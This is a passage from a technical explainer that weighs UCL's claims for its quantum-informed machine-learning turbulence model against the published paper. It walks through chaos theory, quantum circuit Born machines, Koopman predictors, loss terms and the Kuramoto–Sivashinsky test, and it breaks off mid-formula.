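# Accuracy, stability and memory results of UCL's quantum-informed model for predicting turbulence

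## What was announced, and the ideas needed to judge it

Quantum-informed machine learning, or QIML, is a method for forecasting chaotic systems such as turbulent flows. A small quantum circuit first learns some of a flow's long-run statistics, which the developers call a quantum prior, or Q-Prior. An ordinary neural network then learns to predict the flow step by step, with a penalty for predictions that stray from those statistics. Maida Wang, Xiao Xue, Mingyang Gao and Peter Coveney of University College London (UCL) developed the method and published their article in *Science Advances* on 17 April 2026.

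*Quantum-informed machine learning for predicting spatiotemporal chaos with practical quantum advantage* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on three systems of increasing difficulty: the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which has chaotic solutions in one dimension; Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid under a wavy force; and a cross-section of turbulent flow through a three-dimensional channel. All the data came from computer simulations, so "correct" throughout means "in agreement with the simulation". A preprint with the same title and a long technical supplement (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) appeared in July 2025. The quantum hardware was a 20-qubit machine from the company IQM, which also supported the research.

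### The three claims

UCL claimed in its press release that the method is about 20% more accurate, stays stable over the long term, and needs hundreds of times less memory. Each claim is based on a different comparison.

In its report on the release, *Research claims quantum boost for computer efficiency*, the trade magazine Lab News compares the model's accuracy with that of "the AI model that did not use the quantum-learned patterns", meaning the same network trained on the same data without the Q-Prior. IQM's *Why Practical Quantum Computing Can’t Wait for Fault Tolerance* (2026) describes the comparison more loosely, as a gain of around a fifth "compared to classical AI", which a reader could easily take to mean the best conventional forecasting models. The article supports only the narrower reading.

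The figure of 20% does not appear in the article's abstract either. Wang and colleagues report there an improvement of up to 17.25% in "predictive distribution accuracy" and up to 29.36% in "full-spectrum fidelity". Both are maximums, and both come from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, the simplest of the three. The science writer Roger Highfield kept to these figures in *From Turbulence to Treatments*, rounding them to 17% and 29%. "About a fifth" is a generous rounding of 17.25%, though Wang and colleagues' margin of 5.25 percentage points either way includes 20%.

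The stability claim is based on two comparisons. In the channel flow, the network without the Q-Prior failed over long forecasts, and the authors report that several other classical models, some of them much larger, also failed. This claim is stronger than the one about accuracy because it includes a comparison with outside models, but the evidence comes mainly from one of the three systems.

Wang and colleagues measure the memory savings by comparing the size of the simulation data with the size of the stored Q-Priors, and report ratios between roughly 200 and 1,200 to one. This comparison involves no rival model, and their abstract correctly describes the result as compression of datasets. The Lab News report puts "far less memory" in the same sentence as the comparison with the other AI model, so most readers would conclude that the forecasting program itself needs less memory to run,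 which the ratios do not show.

Maida Wang went further, telling the press that the method appears to demonstrate "quantum advantage", meaning that a quantum computer does something classical computing alone cannot. The article is more cautious: "We do not assert that QIML holds an unassailable advantage." Coveney, in an interview for the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre's *Better Forecasts and more detailed Models* (2026), described the benefit as "a representational and memory advantage" that leads to better forecasts. Judging these claims depends on what "accurate" and "memory" mean, and explaining those terms requires a little chaos theory.

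### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, even though its rules contain no randomness. Suppose that two copies of such a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. After a time t the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(t/τ),

until it becomes as large as the system's ordinary swings and can grow no further. The constant τ is the Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

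The logistic map, a standard toy example, shows the effect and can be run on a pocket calculator. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. If one run starts at 0.3000 and another at 0.3001, both are at 0.022 after four steps. After ten they are at 0.043 and 0.010, and after fourteen they are at 0.05 and 1.00, nearly opposite ends of the range. The gap doubles at each step on average, so the Lyapunov time of this system is about 1.4 steps.

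Measuring the starting point more precisely extends the forecast only a little. If the second run starts a thousand times closer to the first, at 0.3000001, the two separate only about ten steps later, because ten doublings multiply the gap by about a thousand. In any chaotic system, the useful length of an exact forecast grows with the logarithm of the starting precision. Doubling that length therefore requires squaring the precision, which eventually becomes impossible.

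Wang and colleagues give the Lyapunov time of their Kolmogorov flow as 500 steps and run their forecasts for 1,000. They write that nobody should expect a forecast to follow the system's true path beyond about one Lyapunov time, so they judge long forecasts by their statistics. This limit is a rule of thumb. A forecast that began with an error of one part in a million would remain useful for about a dozen Lyapunov times, but neural networks make far larger errors at every step, so the shorter limit is reasonable for them.

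### What remains predictable: the invariant measure

If the logistic map runs for a million steps, x spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, from almost any starting value. These percentages are the same for the two runs that separated at step fourteen. Someone who can't predict x at step one million can therefore still say that it has a one-in-five chance of being below 0.1.

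The invariant measure is the full version of this information: the distribution that describes how often a system visits each of its possible states over a long time. In symbols, if F is the rule that moves the system forward one step, a distribution μ is invariant when

μ(F⁻¹(A)) = μ(A)

for every region A of possible states. The left side is the probability of the states that are about to land in A, and the right side is the probability of A itself. When the two agree everywhere, a step forward in time moves individual states around but leaves every region's share as it was. Errors in the starting state do not spoil a forecast of this kind, since almost every start leads to the same distribution.

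The invariant measure of a fluid is too large to write down. One state of the Kolmogorov flow is a velocity field on a grid of 64 by 64 points, or 4,096 numbers, and the measure is a distribution over all possible combinations of those numbers. Researchers therefore look at summaries of it, such as how often each velocity occurs, what the average flow looks like, and how energy divides between large and small swirls.

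The Q-Prior is also a fairly narrow summary. In a June 2026 follow-up, *Foundations of Practical Quantum Advantage in Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Chaos*, Wang, Xue and colleagues describe their earlier prior as a "single-site construction" and extend it to several points at once. A single-site distribution covers how often each value occurs at a point, regardless of what is happening at neighbouring points. If the 4,096 values in a snapshot of a turbulent flow were shuffled at random, their distribution would stay the same but the swirls would disappear. So where the April article refers to learning the invariant measure, it is safer to read "learning one aspect of the invariant measure".

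### Rollouts and the build-up of errors

The networks in the article predict one step ahead. To get a longer forecast, the researchers feed each predicted frame back in as the next input, hundreds of times over. This is a rollout, and it has two sources of error: the network makes a fresh mistake at each step, and chaos enlarges the mistakes already there. If each fresh mistake has size ε and small errors grow by a factor a per step, then in the worst case, where all the mistakes push the same way, the error after n steps is

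ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = ε(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1).

With a Lyapunov time of 500 steps, a is about 1.002, and the total error after 1,000 steps is roughly 3,200ε. Without chaos it would be 1,000ε, so chaos makes the error about three times larger over a forecast of this length. The rest comes from the network's own mistakes accumulating. Training could improve the forecast by reducing those mistakes, although it can't reduce the chaos.

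Errors also tend to grow for a reason the formula leaves out. During ordinary training, the network receives only correct fields as inputs, but in a rollout its inputs are its own slightly wrong predictions, which look less and less like the training data. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the predictions of classical models "eventually drift or collapse to an unphysical static state".

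"Stable over the long term" should be read as ruling out both of those endings. A frozen picture of a flow is stable in the everyday sense, but it is one of the failures the method is meant to prevent. A good rollout keeps moving, and its statistics stay close to those of the simulation. It doesn't have to show the same swirls in the same places as the simulation, and after enough Lyapunov times it can't.

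### Qubits and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit is a combination of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes and |α|² + |β|² = 1. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so ten qubits have 1,024 and fifteen have 32,768. The circuit is a sequence of adjustable operations on these amplitudes. Some of these operations entangle the qubits, which means that describing each qubit separately no longer fully describes the register, and measurements of different qubits can be correlated. This lets a few hundred adjustable settings shape a distribution over thousands of outcomes.

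Nobody can read the amplitudes directly, however. A measurement destroys the original state and returns a single string of n bits, with a probability equal to the squared size of that string's amplitude. A theorem called Holevo's bound limits the classical information anyone can extract from n qubits to n bits. To estimate the distribution, one has to prepare and measure the state repeatedly. Wang and colleagues did so 20,000 times in each round of training. That averages about 20 results for each of the 1,024 possible strings, enough to estimate a typical string's probability to within about a fifth. For QIML, the circuit is best thought of as a random-number generator with adjustable odds. It produces samples from a distribution, and no one can use it to recover the snapshots it was trained on.

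### Three meanings of "accurate"

The plainest meaning is that the predicted field is right at each moment. The usual yardstick is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the predicted values ûᵢ and the simulated values uᵢ over the N points of the grid:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (ûᵢ − uᵢ)².

Because MSE squares the errors, it falls by a larger percentage than the typical error does. A 17.25% cut in MSE leaves 82.75% of it, and the square root of 0.8275 is about 0.91, so the typical error in velocity falls by about 9%.

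MSE also becomes misleading once a forecast has lost track of the true state. Suppose the velocities vary around their average with variance σ². A rollout with perfect statistics but with its swirls in unrelated places has an expected MSE of 2σ², while a motionless picture of the average flow has an MSE of σ². The motionless picture has half the error even though it contains no turbulence. It makes sense that the article's MSE figures for predicted fields cover only the first 100 steps.

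A forecast can also be accurate in its distribution of velocities. The test is to count how often each value occurs in a long rollout, regardless of when, and compare the counts with those from the simulation. Wang and colleagues define the 17.25% in the body of the article as the reduction in the MSE of the predicted fields, which measures whether the model predicts the right field at the right moment over a short stretch, although the abstract's phrase "predictive distribution accuracy" suggests that the figure refers to the distribution. The best-known figure from the announcement therefore has little bearing on long-term statistics, which the Q-Prior is supposed to improve.

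The remaining meaning concerns the energy spectrum. Any flow field is a sum of waves of different lengths, and the spectrum E(k) gives the kinetic energy in the waves of each wavenumber k. Low wavenumbers correspond to large swirls and high ones to fine detail. Networks that train on MSE tend to blur the fine detail, because a blurred guess has a lower MSE than a sharp one in slightly the wrong place. Their predicted spectra therefore have too little energy at high k. The 29.36% in the abstract is a reduction in the error of the spectrum.

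Velocity distributions and spectra reveal different faults. The shuffled snapshot would pass the velocity test but fail badly on the spectrum, because shuffling moves energy from large scales to small ones. The spectrum can miss faults too. If every wave keeps its strength but is shifted sideways by a random amount, E(k) stays the same while the recognisable vortices disappear. Doing well on both tests is harder than doing well on either alone, but a model that does so may still be no use for predicting where a particular vortex will be.

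### Three meanings of "memory"

The "hundreds of times" in the announcement is the ratio of the disk space taken up by the simulated flow fields to that taken up by the settings of the trained quantum circuits. The two sets of files have different contents, because the settings hold only a statistical summary of the flow fields.

Memory can also mean the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. A single Q-Prior has fewer than 300, but in the preprint's supplement, Wang and colleagues list 4,534,872 for the network that makes the forecasts, and a QIML forecast needs all of them. The two neural operators compared with it (networks that map one field to another) have about 36 million and 46 million. QIML's forecasting network is thus eight to ten times smaller than the neural operators, but it would be just as small without any quantum circuit.

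When people hear that an AI model needs less memory, they probably think of the memory a program occupies while it runs. Neither the article nor the supplement reports a measurement of this, but the method's design makes it fairly clear that a finished QIML model should need the same amount as its classical twin. The Q-Prior acts only during training, through the penalty, and Coveney confirmed to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that forecasting requires no quantum data transfer. The finished model is therefore the same network with different parameter values, which take up about 18 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. Training offers no obvious saving either, because the network still learns from the simulated flow fields and needs the Q-Prior as well.

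## How the quantum circuit guides the classical model

To build a QIML model, the researchers first simulate a flow and save snapshots of it, using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They train the quantum circuit until its measurement results match certain statistics of the snapshots, then freeze its settings and save the resulting distribution. Next, they train the classical network on pairs of consecutive snapshots, with a penalty for outputs whose statistics differ from those of the saved distribution. The trained network then forecasts without the quantum circuit, on ordinary hardware.

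Information passes only from the circuit to the network. Wang and colleagues describe the two in their supplement as operating in a "tightly coupled feedback loop", but in their methods section the circuit stays fixed while the network trains. The public code matches the methods section. Its README lists separate scripts for training the circuits and the networks, and the network scripts load the Q-Prior, the list of probabilities produced by the circuits, from a saved file.

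### Training the circuit

The circuit is a quantum circuit Born machine, a standard design that predates QIML. A tutorial from the quantum software project PennyLane, for instance, trains one on tiny images of bars and stripes. The name comes from the Born rule, the physicists' term for the squared-amplitude rule that governs measurement results:

p(x) = |⟨x|U(θ)|0⟩|².

Here |0⟩ is the register with every qubit set to 0, U(θ) is the sequence of operations, θ is the set of adjustable angles in that sequence, and ⟨x| picks out the amplitude of the bit string x. For one qubit rotated once by an angle θ, the rule reduces to p(0) = cos²(θ/2) and p(1) = sin²(θ/2), so a 60-degree rotation gives a 75% probability of measuring 0 and a 25% probability of measuring 1.

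The circuit repeats a layer between three and eight times. Each layer rotates every qubit about three axes and then applies controlled-Z gates, which entangle neighbouring qubits. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuit has ten qubits and four layers, so it has 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 rotation angles. The register always starts at zero, and the researchers use flow data only when they compare the circuit's output with the target. This avoids the slow step of loading a large classical dataset into a quantum state, a known weakness of many quantum machine-learning methods.

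For the comparison, Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs nothing more than a batch of samples from each side. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two outcomes, typically 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. In words, the squared MMD is

(average similarity within the data) + (average similarity within the circuit's samples) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

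If both batches come from the same distribution, a data sample resembles a circuit sample as much as it resembles another data sample, so the terms cancel on average. With a suitable kernel, they cancel on average only when the distributions match.

Suppose all the data fall in one bin of a histogram and all the circuit's samples fall in the next bin. With a bell-shaped kernel one bin wide, the squared MMD is 0.79. If the samples are three bins away, it is 1.98. The score therefore gets lower as the samples get closer to the data, even before any land in the right bin, and an optimiser can use that change to adjust the circuit's angles. For two of the three flows, the researchers ran this process on an emulator, an ordinary program that calculates what a noise-free circuit would output. They used a quantum processor only for the channel flow.

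The length of training is uncertain, because the methods section gives 50 rounds, the supplement gives 400 to 500, and the example commands in the README use 300 or 500. "Trained once" means that training finishes before the classical network starts, not that there is only one circuit. The supplement counts one trained circuit for each of 1,200 simulated trajectories of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system and one for each of 595 snapshots of the channel flow. The network probably trains against a pooled distribution from many circuits, since the README includes a separate aggregation step and each network script loads a single prior file.

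### The Koopman predictor

The classical network is built around the Koopman operator. The underlying idea is that a nonlinear rule can become linear if one follows well-chosen functions of the state instead of the state itself. Take a system with two variables that change at each step as follows:

x → 0.9x, y → 0.5y + x².

The x² term makes the rule nonlinear. But if we add a third quantity, w = x², its rule is w → 0.81w, and the rule for y becomes y → 0.5y + w. Each new value is now a weighted sum of the old ones, so a single three-by-three matrix can advance the system one step.

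In general, if f is the rule that advances the state x by one step and g is any function of the state, the Koopman operator K is defined by

(Kg)(x) = g(f(x)).

The Koopman operator turns a quantity measured now into the same quantity measured one step later. It is always linear, but for a turbulent flow it generally acts on infinitely many functions, so the network has to learn a finite set that works well enough.

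The predictor has three parts. An encoder φ turns a flow field u into a shorter list of numbers z, a matrix K multiplies that list, and a decoder ψ turns the result back into a flow field:

z = φ(uₜ), z′ = Kz, ûₜ₊₁ = ψ(z′).

For the two-dimensional flows, the encoder reduces the 4,096 velocities on the grid to 512 numbers, so K is a 512-by-512 matrix with about 262,000 entries. Most of the network's 4.5 million parameters are in the encoder and decoder, which perform the nonlinear transformations.

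Wang and colleagues train K to be nearly unitary. A real matrix K is unitary if KᵀK = I, where I is the identity matrix, which means it can rotate or reflect the vector of 512 numbers but cannot change its length. Keeping K close to unitary limits how much the vector shrinks or grows when K is applied many times. A matrix that shrinks its input by 1% per step leaves 0.004% of it after 1,000 steps, and one that enlarges it by 1% per step makes it about 21,000 times bigger.

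The unitary matrix gives only limited protection against growing errors, because the encoder and decoder are not restricted in the same way. In a rollout, the network decodes each prediction into a flow field and encodes it again before the next step. A unitary matrix preserves the distance between any two lists of numbers, but nearby states in a chaotic system must move apart. All of that separation must come from the encoder and decoder, where errors can grow too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preserving statistics among the encoded numbers does not guarantee the right statistics in the flow, and they give this as their reason for adding the Q-Prior.

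### The terms of the loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. In the main text it has four terms:

L = L_recon + L_unitary + λ_KL L_KL + λ_MMD L_MMD.

L_recon is the squared difference between the predicted next frame and the simulated one. L_unitary is the sum of the squared entries of KᵀK − I, which is zero when K is exactly unitary. The other two terms compare the statistics of the predicted frame with the Q-Prior. The researchers chose the weights of these two terms, λ_KL and λ_MMD, by experiment.

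L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If q̂ is the distribution found in the predicted frame and p is the Q-Prior, it is

D(q̂‖p) = Σ q̂(x) ln[q̂(x)/p(x)].

For example, a histogram might have four bins, running from strongly negative to strongly positive velocities. The Q-Prior gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, while the network predicts 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Each outer bin contributes 0.05 × ln(0.5) = −0.035, and each middle bin contributes 0.45 × ln(1.125) = 0.053. The total is about 0.037 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

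The prediction contains half as many strong velocities as it should. If the network moves 0.01 of probability from each middle bin to the outer bin beside it, the divergence drops to 0.023, so training pushes the network to produce frames with more extreme values. Only the reconstruction term guides where in the frame those values should appear.

The order of the two distributions in D(q̂‖p) also matters. If the prediction lost all its strong velocities, leaving 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the divergence would be only 0.22 nats, because an empty bin in the prediction adds nothing to the sum. With the order reversed, the penalty would be infinite. The chosen order therefore penalises a model rather lightly for underpredicting strong velocities. This may help to explain why, as Wang and colleagues report in the supplement, training with the KL term alone often ended in a "low-variance mean-field solution",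 a smooth field close to the average.

They added L_MMD to deal with this. It is the measure used to train the circuit, here applied to the predicted frame and the Q-Prior. Unlike the KL divergence, which treats bins as unrelated labels, it accounts for which bins are close together. This helps when there are many bins. A channel-flow frame has 4,096 values, and the largest circuit has 32,768 possible outcomes. If those outcomes are the histogram bins, a single frame leaves at least seven-eighths of them empty, so even a perfect frame would look quite different from the prior in a bin-by-bin comparison.

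For the channel flow, the loss has a further term, the peak loss, which adds up the squared differences between the highest bins of the two histograms. In the four-bin example, with the two highest bins, this would be 2 × (0.45 − 0.4)² = 0.005. As written, the formula compares only the heights of the peaks, so the KL and MMD terms are still needed to match their positions. The supplement's final formula leaves out the unitarity term, probably by mistake, since an earlier formula in the same passage includes it.

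All these penalties apply to a prediction one step ahead from a correct frame. The published algorithm contains no long rollout during training, so any improvement in long forecasts has to come from better single steps. This is plausible because squared error favours slightly blurred predictions, and if blurring removed 0.1% of the velocity fluctuations at each step, only 37% would remain after 1,000 steps. The statistical terms discourage this blurring throughout training, but they do not expose the network to its own accumulated errors, so they do not address one of the main causes of drift.

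### The earlier classical method

The idea of steering a network towards an invariant measure did not start with quantum computing. Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *DySLIM*, proposed it as a general method for chaotic systems. They began with a strict requirement: find the network with the smallest prediction error among those whose invariant measure matches that of the true system. Since this is impossible to solve directly, they replaced the requirement with a penalty,

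L(θ) + λD(μ*, μ_θ),

where μ* is the true measure, μ_θ is the network's, and D is a distance between them. The prediction error L has to stay. A network that simply returned its input would preserve every distribution perfectly and forecast nothing. The reconstruction term in QIML has the same job.

Schiff and colleagues chose MMD as the distance D. They rejected the KL divergence because it ignores how far apart two states are and can be undefined when two distributions don't overlap. They sample the network's own measure by starting from correct states and running the network forward for one or more steps, then compare the results with real states. Each sample is a complete state of the system (4,096 numbers in their Kolmogorov flow), so their penalty can respond to the arrangement of the swirls as well as to how often each velocity occurs.

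The network's states can be compared either with the original batch of correct states or with the states that the true system reaches after the same amount of time. Schiff and colleagues found that the first comparison became uninformative as the number of variables grew, because the samples lay far apart and covered only a little of the attractor, the set of states where the system ends up. They switched it off for their main Kolmogorov results. QIML also compares predictions with a fixed reference, but it avoids this problem by reducing each frame to a much simpler distribution, which discards most of the spatial information.

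Schiff and colleagues tested DySLIM on three systems, including the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow, which UCL later used. On Kolmogorov flow with one-step training, the penalty cut the error in the velocity distribution by about two-thirds and the error in the energy spectrum by about a third, but a version of the spectrum measure that gives more weight to energetic scales got worse. The penalty added little computing time. One set of training runs took 76 hours with it and 74 without it.

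Wang and colleagues object that methods like DySLIM depend on estimating measures from trajectory samples, which they say can be computationally demanding and inaccurate in high dimensions. The running times are evidence against the objection about computation, at least for systems of this size. The objection about accuracy is stronger, given the result of the fixed comparison, but the Q-Prior also comes from a finite set of simulated snapshots, and it avoids the difficulty mainly by describing much less. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues name DySLIM as an inspiration for the combined KL and MMD penalty. QIML adds a quantum circuit as the source of the target distribution.

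### What the Q-Prior holds

The examples so far have treated each circuit outcome as a range of velocities. In the methods section, however, Wang and colleagues write that each bit string corresponds to one position on the simulation grid, and that training makes the string's probability match the normalised flow speed there. Under this reading, the Q-Prior maps where the flow is fast.

The same prior, (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), means different things under the two readings. If the bins are velocity ranges, strong velocities in either direction make up a fifth of the flow, wherever they occur. If they are positions across a channel, the fluid in the middle moves four times as fast as the fluid near the walls. A prediction of (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) has the same divergence of 0.037 nats in both cases, but the network has to correct it differently. It has to produce more extreme velocities somewhere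 in the frame if the bins are velocity ranges, and speed up the flow near the walls if they are positions.

Most of the evidence favours velocity ranges. Elsewhere in the supplement, Wang and colleagues say they made the targets by "binning velocity fields" into one-dimensional histograms. They also built a classical substitute for the Q-Prior that takes a single velocity as its input, without a position, and they say it learned the same target quantity from the same data. For two of the systems, the prior data files named in the README have names containing "pdf", the usual abbreviation for probability density function. Coveney also told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the circuit reproduces the system's "invariant velocity distribution".

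The qubit counts also suggest that the circuit's bit strings represent histogram bins rather than positions. Matching each bit string to one grid point would take nine qubits for the 512 points of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky grid and twelve for the 4,096 points of the two-dimensional flows, but the circuits in the article have ten or fifteen. (The README's example for Kolmogorov flow uses fifteen where the article gives ten, but neither is twelve.) A position map would therefore need a separate grid, whereas a histogram can have any number of bins.

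In the revised version of the June follow-up, *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) classify Q-Priors by k, the number of locations that each one describes jointly. The April article's prior is single-site (k = 1), and they write that it "cannot resolve" spatial correlations. They also use a k = 1 prior in a new channel-flow experiment and say that it constrains only the overall distribution of velocities.

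This is hard to reconcile with the April article's explanation of why a quantum circuit should help. Wang and colleagues suggest that chaotic flows contain "non-local" correlations, meaning statistical links between distant parts of the flow, and that entanglement lets a small circuit capture them. They present this as a hypothesis, but much of their case for a specifically quantum benefit depends on it. Neither a histogram of single velocities nor a map of average speeds contains such links. The map can be identical whether two distant points always speed up together or one always slows down when the other speeds up.

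Entanglement has a different role in the circuit. If the four bins of the earlier example are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, two qubits without entanglement always satisfy p(00) × p(11) = p(01) × p(10). Here the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.16, so even this simple histogram requires entangled qubits. But the correlation is between the two digits of a bin's label, not between two places in the fluid, and an ordinary computer can store the same histogram as four numbers.

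A related problem is that the supplement's theoretical argument concerns far larger circuits than the ten- and fifteen-qubit ones the team trained. It treats each bit string as a coarse description of the system's entire state, with a length proportional to the number of variables. Even at one bit per variable, that would take 512 qubits for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system and 4,096 for Kolmogorov flow. A circuit that large could in principle represent links between distant points, and the argument may be sound for it, although according to the supplement a rigorous proof is still missing.

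A circuit needs a separate group of qubits for each location to hold spatial correlations. In the June paper, Wang and colleagues use two groups of five. Each group labels 32 velocity ranges at one location, and the ten qubits together cover all 1,024 combinations. The two velocities are statistically independent unless the groups are entangled with each other. Entanglement lets the circuit represent the tendency of a high velocity at one location to accompany a high velocity at the other. The April article appealed to this property, which requires k to be at least 2.

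A single-site prior can still be useful. A histogram's average squared velocity fixes the total energy of the flow's waves, so the predictions of a network that matches the histogram can't fade into a uniform average. The histogram doesn't determine how that energy divides between large and small swirls, so the network has to learn this from the simulated frames through the reconstruction term. Any improvement in the energy spectrum other than in its total is therefore an indirect effect of the Q-Prior.

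The new channel-flow experiment supports this. Without a prior, the forecasts collapsed to a nearly smooth flow, while a single-site (k = 1) prior was enough to restore the turbulent structure near the walls. Preventing the collapse therefore did not require information about correlations between distant points. The network's one-step predictions reached 89.5% agreement with unseen data using the single-site prior, and 93.4% after the researchers added a two-point constraint. They attribute the improvement to the spatial information, but the two figures come from different stages of one training run, so some of it may be due to longer training.

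## The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation: where the headline accuracy figures come from

Wang and colleagues first tested QIML on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, and both percentages in their abstract come from this test. Yoshiki Kuramoto and Gregory Sivashinsky derived the equation in the late 1970s to describe how a flame front becomes unstable. It is one of the simplest partial differential equations with chaotic solutions, and because it has only one spatial dimension, simulating it takes little computing time.

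Researchers had used machine learning to forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation long before QIML. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported on a University of Maryland team, led by the chaos theorist Edward Ott, that used a method called reservoir computing. Jaideep Pathak, the lead author, called the equation "a test bed for studying turbulence and spatiotemporal chaos". Herbert Jaeger, a computational scientist in Bremen, found it "really amazing how far into the future they predict". A new forecasting method should do well on this equation, but success here is weak evidence that the method can handle a turbulent fluid.

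### The equation, term by term

The equation is

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x² + μ ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0,

where u(x, t) is a single number, usually thought of as a velocity, at each position x along a line and each time t. Wang and colleagues set both constants, ν and μ, to 1. They also join the ends of the line to make a loop, so that a wave leaving at one end comes back in at the other.

The first term is the rate at which u changes, and the other three determine that rate. The term u ∂u/∂x carries each part of the pattern along at its own speed u, so high parts catch up with low parts ahead of them and the slope between them steepens. The second-derivative term is diffusion with its sign reversed, so it makes bumps grow instead of smoothing them out. The fourth-derivative term damps the pattern, especially the finest ripples.

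The balance between growth and damping depends on the length of the ripple. For a small ripple sin(kx), taking two derivatives brings out a factor of k² and taking four brings out k⁴, so the ripple grows at the rate

s = k² − k⁴.

The growth rate is positive when k is between 0 and 1. Therefore, ripples longer than 2π, or about 6.3 units, grow, and shorter ones fade. Growth is fastest at k = 1/√2, a wavelength of about 8.9 units.

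With these terms alone, the long ripples would grow forever. To see what stops them, multiply the equation by u and add up the result around the loop:

d/dt ∫ ½u² dx = ∫ (∂u/∂x)² dx − ∫ (∂²u/∂x²)² dx.

The steepening term has disappeared because u² ∂u/∂x is the slope of u³/3, and the slopes of any quantity add up to zero around a closed loop. The term therefore doesn't change the total energy. It moves energy from the long, growing ripples to the short, fading ones, which keeps the solution within bounds.

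The length of the loop affects how chaotic the result is. A short loop can settle into a steady pattern or a travelling wave, while a loop 60 units long has room for nine growing ripples, which interfere with one another. Wang and colleagues do not state the length of their loop, the time between frames or the Lyapunov time for this system, so it is hard to say how demanding the test was or how far ahead 100 steps is.

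### The experiment

The dataset contains 1,200 simulated trajectories, each with 2,000 frames of 512 points, or about 1.2 billion values. Wang and colleagues generated it with a community fluid-dynamics code and note that work on DySLIM, the earlier classical method, used the same data.

The researchers split the trajectories 80/10/10, probably keeping each one whole and using 960 for training, 120 for validation and 120 for testing. They call the split "chronological", which could instead mean that they cut each trajectory into early, middle and late parts. But the last tenth of a trajectory is only 200 frames, too short to check a 500-step forecast.

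The researchers trained two versions of the Koopman predictor, with and without the Q-Prior, for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) each. They reduced each trajectory to 256 frames of 128 points to train the Q-Prior's ten-qubit, 120-angle circuits.

This system gives another reason to read the Q-Prior as a histogram of velocities. Every position on the loop is equivalent, so the average velocity over a long enough time is the same everywhere. A map of these averages would be flat and give the network almost no information.

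The design may have favoured QIML slightly. If the pooled prior drew on the circuits for all 1,200 trajectories, including the 120 in the test set, the QIML network trained with some statistical information about its test data. The benefit would be small, because all the trajectories should share nearly the same long-run statistics. It may not have arisen at all, since the example command in Wang and colleagues' README uses only 500 trajectories.

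For the test, both networks produced 500-step rollouts, which the researchers compared with the simulation and with each other.

### What changed when they added the prior

The most visible difference was a drift in position. On a plot with time on the horizontal axis and position on the vertical axis, each hump in the solution appears as a stripe. Wang and colleagues report that the network without the prior reproduced the general pattern of stripes, but that they gradually drifted upward. With the prior, the stripes stayed much closer to those in the simulation.

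It isn't obvious why a histogram should prevent drift, since sliding a whole frame sideways leaves every velocity in it unchanged. The average velocity may provide the link. Adding a constant c to u gives another solution of the equation, in which the same humps move at an extra speed c. If the average velocity in a network's predictions crept upward, the humps could therefore drift, and a penalty based on the histogram would discourage that rise. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation. They attribute the drift to accumulated errors, "likely due to the absence of prior information".

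Drift can account for a lot of squared error. If a forecast shifts a ripple of wavelength λ and variance σ² sideways by a distance d, its MSE is

2σ²(1 − cos(2πd/λ)).

A forecast shifted by one-sixth of a wavelength has an MSE of σ², the same as a flat forecast. For the fastest-growing ripple, that shift is only 1.5 units. Part of the improvement in MSE may therefore come from keeping the humps in the right place.

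The velocity distributions also differed, especially in their tails. The network without the prior produced too many extreme values, whereas blurred predictions would have too few. The KL term in the loss is well suited to correcting this fault because it penalizes an excess of extreme values more than a shortage by the same factor. Suppose that the Q-Prior gives extreme velocities a probability of 0.1%, and that each velocity is counted simply as extreme or not. A prediction with ten times too many extreme values has a divergence of 0.014 nats, while one with ten times too few has 0.0007, about a twentieth as much.

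Wang and colleagues report that the Q-Prior reduced the error for values of |u| above 4 almost a hundredfold. This is the largest improvement in the test and the one most directly connected to what the Q-Prior contains. They do not specify which error they mean, but the context suggests the error in the probability of such values. If the true probability were 0.1% and the unguided network predicted 0.2%, a hundredfold smaller error would bring the prediction to 0.101%. If they squared the error first, the typical error fell only tenfold, and the prediction would be 0.11%. Either would be a good result, but extreme values are rare, so the improvement has little effect on the forecast's overall accuracy.

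The network without the prior put too much energy into the large scales. Adding the prior reduced the MSE of the energy spectrum by 29.36%. A sideways drift doesn't affect the spectrum, so this reduction is evidence that the prior improved more than positioning.

The abstract calls this "full-spectrum fidelity", which may suggest too much about the fine detail. Energy falls steeply towards small scales, so the largest waves dominate the MSE unless the researchers took logarithms first, which they do not mention. A 10% error in a wave with an energy of 1 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a wave with an energy of 0.001 adds only 0.000001. The 29.36% could therefore come almost entirely from correcting the excess at large scales. Wang and colleagues report that the spectrum with the prior follows the simulation closely at all scales, but they give no separate figure for the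 small ones.

They also measured how quickly the velocity at a fixed point loses its resemblance to earlier values. For a series of N velocities uᵢ with average ū, the autocorrelation after a delay of m steps is

C(m) = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(uᵢ₊ₘ − ū) / Σ(uᵢ − ū)²,

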